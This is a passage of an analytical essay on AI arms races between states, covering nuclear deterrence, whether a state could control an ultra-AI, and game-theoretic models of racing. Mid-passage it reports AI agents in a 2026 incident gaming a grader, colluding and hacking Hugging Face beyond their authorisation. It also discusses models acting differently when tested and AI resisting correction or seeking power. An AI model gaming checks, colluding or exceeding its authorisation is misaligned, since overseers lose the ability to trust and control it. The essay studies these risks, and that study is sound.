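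Numbers are again a problem for missile defence. If one surviving submarine fired 200 warheads and the defence stopped 99 in every 100, two would still get through on average. The retaliating country could add decoys, or missiles that change course at random. It could also use other weapons. Russia, worried about American defences, has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon suggests that states might even smuggle small nuclear bombs into an enemy's territory in advance, as criminals smuggle drugs.

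In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) makes a stronger case for the attacker, based on cost. He thinks a disarming strike has so far been physically possible but too expensive. By the mid-2030s, he argues, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by 90%. The leading state could then afford fleets of radar satellites to spot the wakes of submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads and kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which he thinks would make leaders more willing to use them. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he adds that all the main technologies are already known.

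Pimpale's figures do not quite support the tenfold saving. In the accounts of two rocket companies he examines, research and development took 28% to 48% of spending, and sales and administration took another 21% or 22%. If AI did all this work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, AI would also have to remove between two thirds and four fifths of the cost of making the product. Pimpale thinks much of that cost can be cut too. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is facing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But the saving would have to extend through the whole supply chain.

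Even a tenfold saving might not be enough. In Pimpale's example of missile defence, an interceptor initially costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, so a tenfold saving would only make their costs equal. To give the defence an advantage, he supposes a $100,000 interceptor, which is a hundredfold saving. A state whose industry had grown tenfold could still outspend its rival at equal prices, so the industrial explosion and Pimpale's argument support each other. Together they are a better argument for the premise than any single wonder weapon, but the build-up they describe would take years and rivals could see it.

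Fearon shows that a state could protect its deterrent if it prepared properly, but not that every state has done so or would have time to. The lag between the leader and its rivals therefore matters here too. Pimpale notes that a rival without equally good AI might have to pay more for each new missile silo than the leader pays to defeat it. Lalwani concedes that a very fast takeoff could change the whole calculation.

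The Cold War was a partial test of this. Winter-Levy says that at times from the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because they had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. It still did not attempt a disarming strike, because American leaders would have needed to be sure of destroying almost all other Soviet nuclear forces as well.

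### Can anyone judge what an ultra-AI could do?

The obvious objection to Fearon is that he lists only countermeasures humans have thought of, and an ultra-AI might find a method that no human has. Zweibelson (2023), in *The Singleton Paradox*, argues that such a machine might develop ideas about war that no human could follow. He recalls that in 1903, a few weeks before the Wright brothers flew, the *New York Times* published an article saying the aeroplane was millions of years away.

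Fearon anticipates this reply and compares it to Calvinball, the game in *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If an AI can break into nuclear command systems, states can disconnect them. If it can then brainwash the officers in charge, Fearon admits that he has no answer. But anyone who allows the AI every power consistent with physics can invent endless threats and no defences. He argues that racing to build such an AI would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with godlike powers.

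He also tries to identify limits that do not depend on intelligence. If a general chooses where to attack by tossing a coin in private, no machine can reliably predict the choice, because it lacks the information. The same problem affects predictions about events that depend on vast numbers of unseen details. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who makes the stronger argument that combining enough sensor data to guarantee a disarming strike may be beyond any possible computer. These limits are real but leave gaps, since an AI that could watch the missile leave its shelter would not need to predict the coin toss.

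The reply is therefore a reason not to be certain that deterrence would survive, but it is not a reason to think that an ultra-AI would probably defeat it. If people cannot judge what such a machine could do, they also cannot know whether there is a way to find every submarine for it to discover. Even an invention that proves sceptics wrong may not let one state defeat all the others, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did not for the United States.

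The owner would share this ignorance. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI that claimed to be certain where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The further its reasoning went beyond human understanding, the less his advisers could check it, and a mistake could destroy American cities. He might come to trust the AI after it had been right about many smaller things, but he could not test this claim without starting the war.

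### A decisive advantage or a temporary one?

The United States was once the only country with nuclear weapons. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* mentions this brief monopoly as one of the episodes from which people draw lessons about superintelligence. The United States did not use its advantage to stop the Soviet Union from catching up, and the monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* points out that the bomb gave the United States unmatched influence, but that the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than ever before.

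An ultra-AI would give its owner a decisive advantage only if the advantage lasted, or if the owner used it to keep rivals from recovering. The race argument depends on one of these conditions, because otherwise the loser can use its nuclear weapons to deter attack until it has its own ultra-AI.

The owner might find it easier to keep its lead by sabotaging its rivals' AI projects than by disarming the rivals. Mueller notes that a state with human-level AI might attack others to preserve its advantage. If it could secretly ruin every training run in a rival country, it would not need to find that country's nuclear-armed submarines. Fearon would reply that a nuclear power can threaten escalation over anything it considers vital, but it is hard to say whether a government would risk its cities over damaged data centres, especially if it could not prove who had damaged them. Sabotage seems the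 most plausible way for a short lead to become a lasting one, and Fearon's defence of nuclear deterrence does not rule it out.

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that the race looks unattractive whether or not deterrence survives. If it survives, the winner will not rule the world, and if it fails, everyone will be in grave danger whoever wins, partly because states will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate. An advocate of racing could answer that if deterrence is going to fail, it is still better to be the state that owns the ultra-AI, but this assumes that its owner would control it.

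A temporary advantage would still be worth having. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine slow the Russian advance, and Fearon thinks that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. These are good reasons to compete over military AI as states compete over other weapons, but much weaker reasons to rush to build an ultra-AI before anyone knows how to control it.

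## Would the state that built an ultra-AI control it?

A state that built an ultra-AI would control it only if the AI obeyed the people running it and those people used it for the state rather than for themselves. A missile has no aims, so whoever can launch it controls it, but an ultra-AI would make its own decisions. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) observes that this autonomy is a large part of what would make an ultra-AI useful in war.

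### How an AI can acquire the wrong goals

Engineers train a modern AI with rewards rather than writing its goals line by line. The AI tries something, a person or a program scores the result, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what the engineers want. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines training an AI to run a business and make money. It might well learn to lie, commit fraud and seek power, because these can be profitable, even though its makers wanted an honest business. AI researchers use the term "alignment problem" for the task of making an AI act as its makers intend.

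An AI's good behaviour in training also doesn't establish what goal it has learned. An AI that gives honest answers may have learned to be honest, or only to avoid lies that its raters would notice. It would get the same score either way, and the difference may not appear until the AI meets a situation that its training did not cover. Rendall and colleagues add that the leading models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes adjust their behaviour. A good test result may therefore show only how the AI acts in tests.

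An AI can be dangerous without being hostile or even conscious. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, and few can be reached if someone switches the AI off. An AI might therefore gather power and resist correction while pursuing an aim that sounds harmless. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking, who compared such an AI to an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant.

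Experts disagree about how likely this is. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year, found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI posed a large threat to human survival or that it posed none.

The standard way to correct a model is to have people rate its answers, then train it to favor the kind they approve of. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad. Aschenbrenner gives the example of an AI that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has just invented. The raters would have no idea whether the code contained a backdoor. In 2023 OpenAI acknowledged that it had no solution for steering an AI much smarter than people.

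Aschenbrenner worked on this problem at OpenAI and still thinks it is solvable. AI assistants could point out suspicious lines of code for people to check, and researchers could learn to look inside a model for signs of deception. He hopes such methods will be enough to control AIs somewhat above the human level, which could then work out how to control their successors. People would then depend on advice from AI when deciding whether to rely on AI. Anthropic's experiment with agents that studied weak supervision was an early step toward having AIs do this research.

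### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

Current AIs already pursue goals that their makers did not intend. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-source AI, although nobody had told them to. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examined the case in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 took part in the attack, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that by working together the agents could pursue goals that none could have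 reached alone.

The agents were trying to do well on a test. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI had given them cybersecurity problems, some impossible, and that the agents looked for ways to make an automated grader accept false solutions. The attack became part of that search. Some agents accepted failure at their own task to help the group.

OpenAI was slow to notice. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents had been hacking into systems for two months before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation and limited it to a single week of that period. Even that week produced far too much material for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. They did not catch it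 lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said that the AI analysis was very credulous and that the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed it. Supervising work that people cannot check is therefore already a problem with AI far less capable than an ultra-AI.

By May, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorisation during internal tests.

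These cases are good evidence that present training methods can produce AIs that break rules to get a better score, and that their makers may not find out for some time. They are much weaker evidence about an ultra-AI. Cheating on a test is very different from having a lasting plan to escape human control, and impossible problems in a test of hacking skill give an agent unusual encouragement to cheat by hacking. People did eventually find out, and OpenAI slowed some of its research and strengthened its monitoring. A more capable AI might understand better what its makers wanted, or it might be better at hiding what it was doing. We can't know which from today's incidents. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. That is an impression rather than a measurement, but she had seen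 the records.

### Speed helps the winner and hinders control

A fast explosion gives the leader a larger advantage and its safety researchers less time. The earlier illustration, with a rival six months behind, shows both effects. Suppose the leader has just completed ten doublings and a proper safety test, which takes a month.

| Returns parameter | Leader's advantage over its rival | Growth in the leader's AI during the test |
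|---|---|---|
| r = 1.5 | 108 times | 6.6 times |
| r = 1.5, but no doubling takes less than one month | 51 times | 2 times |
| r = 1 | 2 times | 1.12 times |
| r = 0.7 | 1.1 times | 1.02 times |

On the fastest path, by the time the laboratory learned whether a model was safe, its newest AI would be more than six times as efficient as that model. On the slowest path, the test result would still be up to date, but the leader would have hardly any advantage. The growth on the fastest path might just mean more copies of an AI that the laboratory already understood, but control becomes much harder if the new systems also think in new ways.

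Aschenbrenner thinks AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it in less than a year, during which AI researchers would make a decade or more of ordinary progress. The final system might have a design that no human safety researcher had studied. Today's models often reason in written English, which lets people look for signs of bad intentions, but he expects a more efficient system to reason in a form that nobody can read. The damage a failure could do would also grow quickly. A model that misbehaves early on might embarrass a company, but one that misbehaves a few months later might have access to military systems. Engineers normally learn from small failures before they face large ones, and they might not have time to do so in a fast explosion.

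Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI development goes twice as fast, each generation of models is available for half as long before the next replaces it, so researchers learn less from it about safety. If AI sped up safety research by the same amount, researchers would do as much safety work on each generation as before. But Aschenbrenner worries that safety research will be harder to automate, because it has fewer reliable measures of success; there is no measure, for example, of whether an AI would remain loyal once it had the power to rebel.

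Katzke and Futerman argue that advocates of racing cannot avoid the problem of control by assuming a slower explosion. If an AI improved gradually, rivals would have time to copy it, steal it or attack the project, and the leader would probably never gain a decisive advantage. They therefore think that loss of control is more likely, as well as more serious, if an AI is powerful enough to give a decisive advantage, since it could also overwhelm the state that built it.

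Premises 2 and 5 thus make each other less likely, though both could still be true, since somebody might find a method of control that works at any speed. Suppose a government thinks fast and slow explosions equally likely, and expects to keep control in 90% of slow ones but only 50% of fast ones. Its overall chance of control is then 70%. But if only a fast explosion would give the winner power over everybody else, the government should use the 50% figure when it decides whether that power is worth racing for.

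### Can a lead buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner agrees that control is difficult and concludes that the United States should get further ahead. In *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a country with a healthy lead can give up part of that lead to make its AI safe. It might delay for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or move much of its computing power from improving AI to controlling it. A country two years ahead would have time for this, but one only two months ahead would have no margin and would almost certainly rush. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would be unstable, because a country that broke it might gain a decisive advantage within months. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he would have it offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for accepting safety rules.

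The growth model gives this plan some support. At r = 1.5, a leader that used three months of a six-month lead for safety work would still be about 32 times ahead when it completed its tenth doubling, compared with 108 times if it had used none. That might still be more than enough. But the plan works only if the lead is large enough, the government knows that it is, and the government is willing to use part of it on safety.

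The overall leads measured in 2026, about four or five months, were too small to absorb a six-month delay, which would put the follower ahead. If public tests overstate the followers' abilities and the true gap is nearly eight months, the same delay would leave the leader less than two months ahead, the situation Aschenbrenner most wants to avoid.

Governments may also misjudge their lead. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise. A state that believed it was six months ahead, but was really two months ahead, would lose its lead by pausing for three. A state that suspected it was overestimating its lead might not dare to pause at all. Theft makes the problem worse, because a rival could steal the leader's model during the pause and keep improving it. Aschenbrenner himself warns that China might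 steal a model this way and, by taking less care, reach superintelligence first.

The hardest condition to meet may be the willingness to slow down and use up the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's term "capability restraint" for the ability to stop or slow AI development when a system becomes too capable to handle safely. Safety tests lose most of their value if nobody can act on a bad result. But a government that has raced because it believes every month could be decisive will find it hard to pause for six months. The evidence would probably be unclear too. Aschenbrenner imagines researchers who have caught their AI misbehaving and adjusted the training until the measurements looked good, but who still do not understand what went wrong when they learn that China has stolen the model.

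The companies have a mixed record. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on controlling superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it broke this promise. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. It later showed, by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, that it can hold back a product to its own disadvantage. But a laboratory can still use a model for research while keeping it from customers, and OpenAI was not risking national defeat by holding it back.

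Rendall and colleagues doubt that the rest of Aschenbrenner's plan would work. China would have to refrain from attacking while it fell behind, then accept American terms. American leaders would also have to want a safety regime once they had the power to impose one. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether an ultra-AI would be aligned.

### The Manhattan trap

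Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that an ultra-AI would give its builder a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that these assumptions make racing self-defeating. A state that tried to win would have to avoid war with its rivals, keep control of the AI, and prevent the people who command it from taking over at home.

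The race risks war because a rival that expects to lose everything has a reason to attack or sabotage the project before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. The rival might not understand what an ultra-AI could do, but then it would not be racing to build one, and the leader would have no need to hurry. The leader might keep its progress secret, which is unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centres. Or the rival might think it had a good chance of winning, but this would require a close race with no time for safety. Their argument is a problem for Aschenbrenner because a lead large enough to allow a long safety delay would also give China more reason to attack.

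Even if the state avoids war and its AI obeys orders, whoever gives those orders, whether a company, a project leader or a part of the security services, could use the AI to defeat the rest of the country as well as a foreign army. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who might refuse to obey them. Aschenbrenner fears that a foreign dictator with a robot army would no longer have to worry about coups or popular revolts, and Katzke and Futerman reply that the same would be true of an American dictator.

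One proposal is that an ultra-AI should put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as we might want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. An AI that obeyed every order would make its commander all-powerful. But to refuse illegal orders, it would have to judge for itself which ones were illegal, so the state's control over it would be less complete. A government could require several officials or branches to approve important commands, but it would have to work out such rules before the AI was ready. Legislators and voters would have little opportunity to help write them if the race were fast and secret.

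Rendall and colleagues give a slightly different list of three dangers in a race: a state could lose, it could provoke a war, or humanity could lose control of AI. Earlier arms races involved the first two dangers, but the third is new because it would defeat the winner along with everyone else. They also warn that early success could make people careless. The absence of nuclear war so far has led governments to behave as if deterrence will never fail, and a few years of obedient AI might make them too ready to trust a disobedient one.

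These arguments show that a state that wins the race could lose nearly everything it hoped to protect. They do not quite show that racing is self-defeating, because the alternative might be worse.

### The best case for racing anyway

Katzke and Futerman give an example that supports the other side. Suppose the United States is about to build an ultra-AI and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. A government that considers domination by China as bad as losing control will go ahead, accepting a 10% chance of human extinction to avoid a 20% chance of national ruin.

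The example depends on treating defeat as no better than extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when he considered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the end of mankind. If China would also have a 10% chance of losing control of its AI, building becomes the worse choice once extinction is more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese domination. Most people would probably say it is, though officials responsible for national defence might not.

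The case for racing is stronger if the rival is careless. If China would lose control half the time, holding back would also carry a 10% chance of extinction (half of 20%), plus a 10% chance of domination. The United States would then do better to build the AI itself, however much worse extinction is than domination. Advocates of racing can add that safety researchers need advanced models, both as subjects of study and as tools, so a country that falls behind may learn less about control.

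But the 10% risk in this example excludes any effect of haste. If hurrying raised the American risk of losing control to 25%, the United States would do better to hold back in both versions, even if extinction were no worse than defeat. The case for racing therefore requires both a dangerous rival and a home country that stays more careful than that rival while trying to go faster.

Even a state that races has a reason to share its safety research, since a rival's uncontrolled AI would threaten it too. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. AI safety methods may be riskier to share because some of them also make AI more useful. For example, training on human ratings made ChatGPT safer and also helped make it a success.

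The 20% chance that China will build an ultra-AI is not fixed either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether a state should hold back if it were certain that its opponent would race. But they think such certainty is implausible, and that a state's decision to race makes its opponent more likely to race too.

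## Why would a state race towards something it fears?

If a state decides not to build an ultra-AI but its rival goes ahead, it still faces whatever risk the rival's haste creates, and it also loses the advantage of building it first. Two governments can therefore both hurry to build one even though they fear it and wish that nobody would hurry.

### Miller's argument

In *Singularity Rising*, James Miller argues that a country with an obedient ultra-AI would control everything, which would make the machine far more useful to its armed forces than atomic weapons. That country could also end its rivals' AI projects at once, so the country in second place would never finish. Rivals might therefore go "full throttle" even if they understood that haste could produce an AI that destroyed the world. They might desperately want an agreement to slow down and still fail to reach one, because they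 face a Prisoners' Dilemma. In this puzzle from game theory, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, they end up worse off than if neither had. Miller later posted passages from the book's fifth chapter in a LessWrong discussion, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*.

Miller illustrated the problem with speeches by an imaginary American president to his generals. In one, the Chinese seed AI program has only twenty software engineers, so the CIA is unlikely to penetrate it, and the American program is also small enough to hide. The president has considered letting each side monitor the other's work, but he rejects the idea because each would set up a fake program for the other to watch while the real one continued in secret. He orders his generals to proceed quickly, although he has no evidence that the Chinese are racing,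 because he could not find out if they were. A project that needed enormous data centres would be harder to hide than twenty engineers, though outsiders might still not know what the computers were doing.

In another speech, the president says he has telephoned the Chinese premier to warn him that China's seed AI might destroy mankind, a risk his own experts put at 20%. The premier denied having such a program and probably thought the warning was a trick. He had good reason to, since the president admits to his generals that he would willingly deceive the Chinese to help his own side win, even if their AI were just as safe. A safety warning is hard to believe when the person giving it would gain from a slower opponent. The president also expects to be able to switch on a seed AI within a year, but says his team could spend a decade perfecting it if there were no Chinese program. The rivalry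 may therefore deprive him of about nine years of safety work.

Cadets and staff at the West Point military academy have reasoned in a similar way. The same discussion quotes a footnote by David Chalmers, who had asked them whether the American government might try to prevent the creation of human-level AI because of the risks of an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that it would not, since this would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first.

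Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that an accident with a seed AI would threaten all of humanity, while the benefits of being first would go to one state. A state that skips a precaution therefore keeps the whole gain in speed but bears only part of the added danger. They also expected the states that were most optimistic or careless about the risk to take the lead. Suppose five governments honestly estimate the same risk at 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The government that believes 5% will go fastest, and if its estimate is too low, the other four will also suffer the consequences.

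History is a poor guide to whether leaders would stop. The scientists who considered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere calculated informally that this was extremely improbable, which in effect told leaders that they did not have to choose between the bomb and avoiding a global catastrophe. As Shulman and Armstrong point out, the case therefore gives little evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon if they did face that choice.

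Miller gave another reason for ignoring a shared danger in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation (MIRI's *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*). He imagined a mine that probably contains mithril, Tolkien's precious metal, but where digging might wake a Balrog, a monster that would destroy civilisation. An investor who refuses to fund the digging changes nothing, because somebody else will fund it, and nations will eventually dig for mithril for its military value. A selfish investor therefore considers only how much his own money adds to the danger. He concludes that it adds almost nothing, and invests so that he can at least share the profits.

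This reasoning, like Vinge's claim that somebody else will always go ahead, is much weaker when there are only two superpowers. The United States could greatly increase the danger by joining a race that China had begun.

Two large states might still race if they feared defeat enough. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a hypothetical case in which military leaders believe they have a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AIs if they give their weapons more autonomy, and a 99% chance of losing a war if they don't. If autonomy removed all risk of defeat, the leaders would do better to accept the gamble unless they thought losing control was at least 9.9 times as bad as losing the war.

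### A game between two states

A simple game shows when this reasoning holds. Each of two states either races or holds back. Winning is worth 100, mutual restraint 80, losing 20, and catastrophe 0, with all values invented for illustration. Mutual restraint scores well because both states are safe and still enjoy the benefits of slower progress. If only one state races, there is a 10% risk of catastrophe, and otherwise that state wins. If both race, the risk rises to 30%, and otherwise each has an even chance of winning.

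A state that races alone can expect 90% of 100, or 90, while the state that holds back can expect 90% of 20, or 18. If both race, each can expect 70% of 60, or 42, since each would average 60 without a catastrophe.

| Our choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 80 | 18 |
| Race | 90 | 42 |

Racing gives us more whatever the rival does, 90 instead of 80 if the rival holds back and 42 instead of 18 if it races. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 42 when they could have had 80 by holding back. They do so knowing that there is a 30% chance of ruin.

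If racing is riskier, the same values can give a different result.

| Risk if one races / if both race | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back while rival races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 30% | 90 | 80 | 42 | 18 | Race |
| 25% / 50% | 75 | 80 | 30 | 15 | Do what the rival does |
| 25% / 80% | 75 | 80 | 12 | 15 | Hold back |

At 25% and 50%, each state does best to match its rival, racing if the rival races and holding back if it holds back. A state should therefore hold back only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will too. Two governments that each thought the other 70% likely to hold back would both race, although both would prefer that neither did. At 25% and 80%, joining the race is more dangerous than losing it, so a state should hold back even if its rival races.

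Each government acts on the risk it believes in, and the two may disagree, so one optimistic government is enough to start a race. A government that believes the figures in the first row will race whatever its rival does. A rival that believes those in the second row would prefer mutual restraint, but it will race too once it sees the first government racing.

The result depends on the chosen values as much as on the risks. The game scores catastrophe at 0 and defeat at 20, which makes human extinction only slightly worse than losing. Suppose a government scored extinction at −150 instead and kept the original risks of 10% and 30%. Racing alone would then be worth 75, less than the 80 from mutual restraint. Joining a race would be worth −3, against 3 for staying out. The government should therefore hold back whether or not its rival races.

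Now suppose that losing is worth 0, the same as catastrophe. A state that holds back while its rival races then gets 0 whatever happens, so racing is the better choice unless disaster is certain. Miller made a similar argument about investors, who he said should be willing to bet everything they own that an asteroid will miss the Earth, because if it hits, they will be dead and the lost money won't matter to them. A government that considers defeat as bad as catastrophe can reason the same way about the danger of ultra-AI.

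A better agreement would also reduce the incentive to race. If mutual restraint were worth 95 to each state, perhaps because they shared the benefits of a safe AI, neither would be tempted to race alone for 90. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* considers the extreme case, in which neither Americans nor Chinese care which government wins, so there is no point in racing.

### Racing on a weak belief

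So far, both states have known that an intelligence explosion is possible. Suppose instead that a government doubts this. If no explosion is possible, a state that races wins nothing and wastes some money and effort. Let this loss be 1 on the same scale.

With the original risks, racing against a restrained rival gains 10 points if an explosion is possible and loses 1 if it isn't. Racing is therefore the better choice if the government thinks the chance of an explosion is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Against a racing rival, the gain is 24 points, so the threshold falls to 1 in 25, or 4%. Even a government that was 90% sure an explosion was impossible would do better to race, whatever its rival did.

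A government that thinks there is a 4% to 9% chance that an explosion is possible would base its decision to race on what it expects its rival to do. At 6%, for example, it would hold back if it knew its rival was holding back, but would race if it thought the rival was more than about 40% likely to be racing. Two such governments could both hold back until each began to suspect that the other believed in an explosion. That suspicion could start a race that neither government's own belief would have started. Rendall and colleagues warn that the mere possibility of a decisive advantage could set off an intense security dilemma, in which each state's attempt to protect itself makes the other feel less safe.

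These thresholds are low because the game sets a small cost for being wrong.

| Cost of a needless race | Belief needed if the rival holds back | Belief needed if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 17% |
| 10 | 50% | 29% |

If a needless race could bring on a war, its expected harm might be well above 1, and a weak belief would no longer be enough to justify racing. The advantage of racing is also tiny near the threshold. The government with a 6% belief gains only half a point out of 100 by joining a race instead of staying out, so a small error in its guesses could make staying out the better choice.

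The cost could also be negative, because AI that never sets off an intelligence explosion might still earn money and strengthen an army. The state would then profit from its effort either way and, given these risks, would need no minimum belief. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) from RAND, an American research organisation, includes such interim returns, along with states' beliefs about the costs and about how soon human-level AI will arrive. But a state could collect most of these returns without skipping safety tests, so they are a reason to invest in AI but not to race in the dangerous sense.

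As before, high stakes alone cannot justify racing. At risks of 25% and 80%, racing does worse than holding back even if an intelligence explosion is known to be possible, so doubt about whether it is possible cannot strengthen the case for racing.

### How much safety would a racer give up?

Real developers decide how careful to be, as well as whether to race. The best-known model of that choice is *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which the LessWrong post *AI arms race* summarises. In the model, several teams try to build the first AI, and each can skimp on safety to finish sooner. A team that wins safely scores 1, and each of the others scores 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If the winner's AI causes a disaster, everyone scores 0. A team does not care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when e is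 1.

"Racing to the Precipice" works out the race's Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In its model, extra teams and extra enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own.

In a simplified version of the game, two teams each have a capability that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Each also chooses a safety level from 0 to 100. Safety slows a team down, so its progress is its capability minus its safety level. The team with more progress wins, and the winner's safety level is the percentage chance that its AI does no harm. Enmity is total (e = 1).

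If nobody knows either team's capability, both choose a safety level of 50, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. One more point of safety would raise a team's chance of having a safe AI from 50% to 51%, but lower its chance of winning from 50% to 49%. The gain and the loss are both a fiftieth of the original chance, so neither team gains by changing its level.

Now suppose that both teams know both capabilities, and that one is 20 points ahead. Because the follower has nothing to lose, it would give up almost all its safety if that let it win. The leader can stay in front only by keeping its own safety no higher than its lead, so its safety is 20 and the chance of disaster is 80%. The average gap between two such teams is 33 points, so the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. This knowledge makes the world safer when one team has a very large lead, but close races are more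 common.

When nobody knows the capabilities, each team's safety level equals the range of capabilities divided by the number of teams and by e, capped at 100. Each of the other rows in this table changes one feature of the first row.

| Version of the game | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, total enmity, capabilities unknown | 50 | 50% |
| Four teams | 25 | 75% |
| Capabilities range only from 0 to 50, so skill matters less | 25 | 75% |
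| A rival's safe win is worth half as much as one's own | 100 | 0% |
| Both teams know both capabilities | 33 on average | 67% on average |

The exact percentages come from the model's simplified rules and have no bearing on real AI projects, but the direction of the changes is more useful. Teams in the model take the least care when they are nearly level and know how close their rivals are. In 2026, tests could hardly separate the best American laboratories, and developers could see from public rankings how close their rivals were.

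Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that the remedy for a close race is a larger American lead. Reducing enmity would also work in the model, without anyone having to fall behind.

Talk of permanent superiority gives rivals more reason to fear losing. Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that democracies should use advanced AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese official who read this would probably conclude that even a safe American victory would be close to the worst possible outcome for China.

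The finding about information seems to contradict Miller, whose president hurried because he could not see what the Chinese were doing, but the players in the two cases have different options. Miller's two states could agree to slow down if each could check on the other, so ignorance prevents an agreement. In *Racing to the Precipice*, every team is already racing and the teams cannot agree to stop, so a team can use information only to judge how careful it can be without losing the race. The model is therefore not a good argument against inspections that form part of an agreement.

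One reader of *AI arms race* also doubted the model's assumption that each team chooses its safety level once and keeps to it until somebody builds the AI. A real laboratory might invest much more in safety if it came to believe that its next system could endanger everyone. Although news of a rival's progress makes the race feel closer, evidence that the technology is more dangerous than either government thought could move both from the first row of the two-state game to the second or third.

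Another reader complained that nothing in the model is specific to AI, since the same payoffs would fit a race to build a superweapon or master bioengineering. Armstrong admitted that the model could fit many problems but thought it fitted AI more naturally than most. He wrote that coming second in a nuclear arms race is not so bad, and that if neither side builds the bomb, both end up about where they would have been anyway, but with more money. AI, by contrast, would bring huge benefits unless it failed just as drastically. Rivals therefore have more to gain from a safe outcome, whoever achieves it, than they had from the bomb.

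A government may find it easier to change the number of teams than the enmity between states. A third reader concluded that small teams should merge into one large team, which could take more care. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* suggests that two governments might be less dangerous than many private developers, because two players have at least some chance of making a treaty. The United States could reduce the number of racers without any agreement with China, because several are American companies subject to its laws. But a merger would increase the danger that a few people would use the AI against their own country.

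### Why the models disagree

Advocates of racing usually have a Prisoners' Dilemma in mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue against this view, illustrate it by giving 4 points to a state that races alone, 3 to each if both hold back, 2 to each if both race, and 0 to a state that holds back alone. Only the ranking of these outcomes matters, and it makes racing the better choice for a state whatever its rival does.

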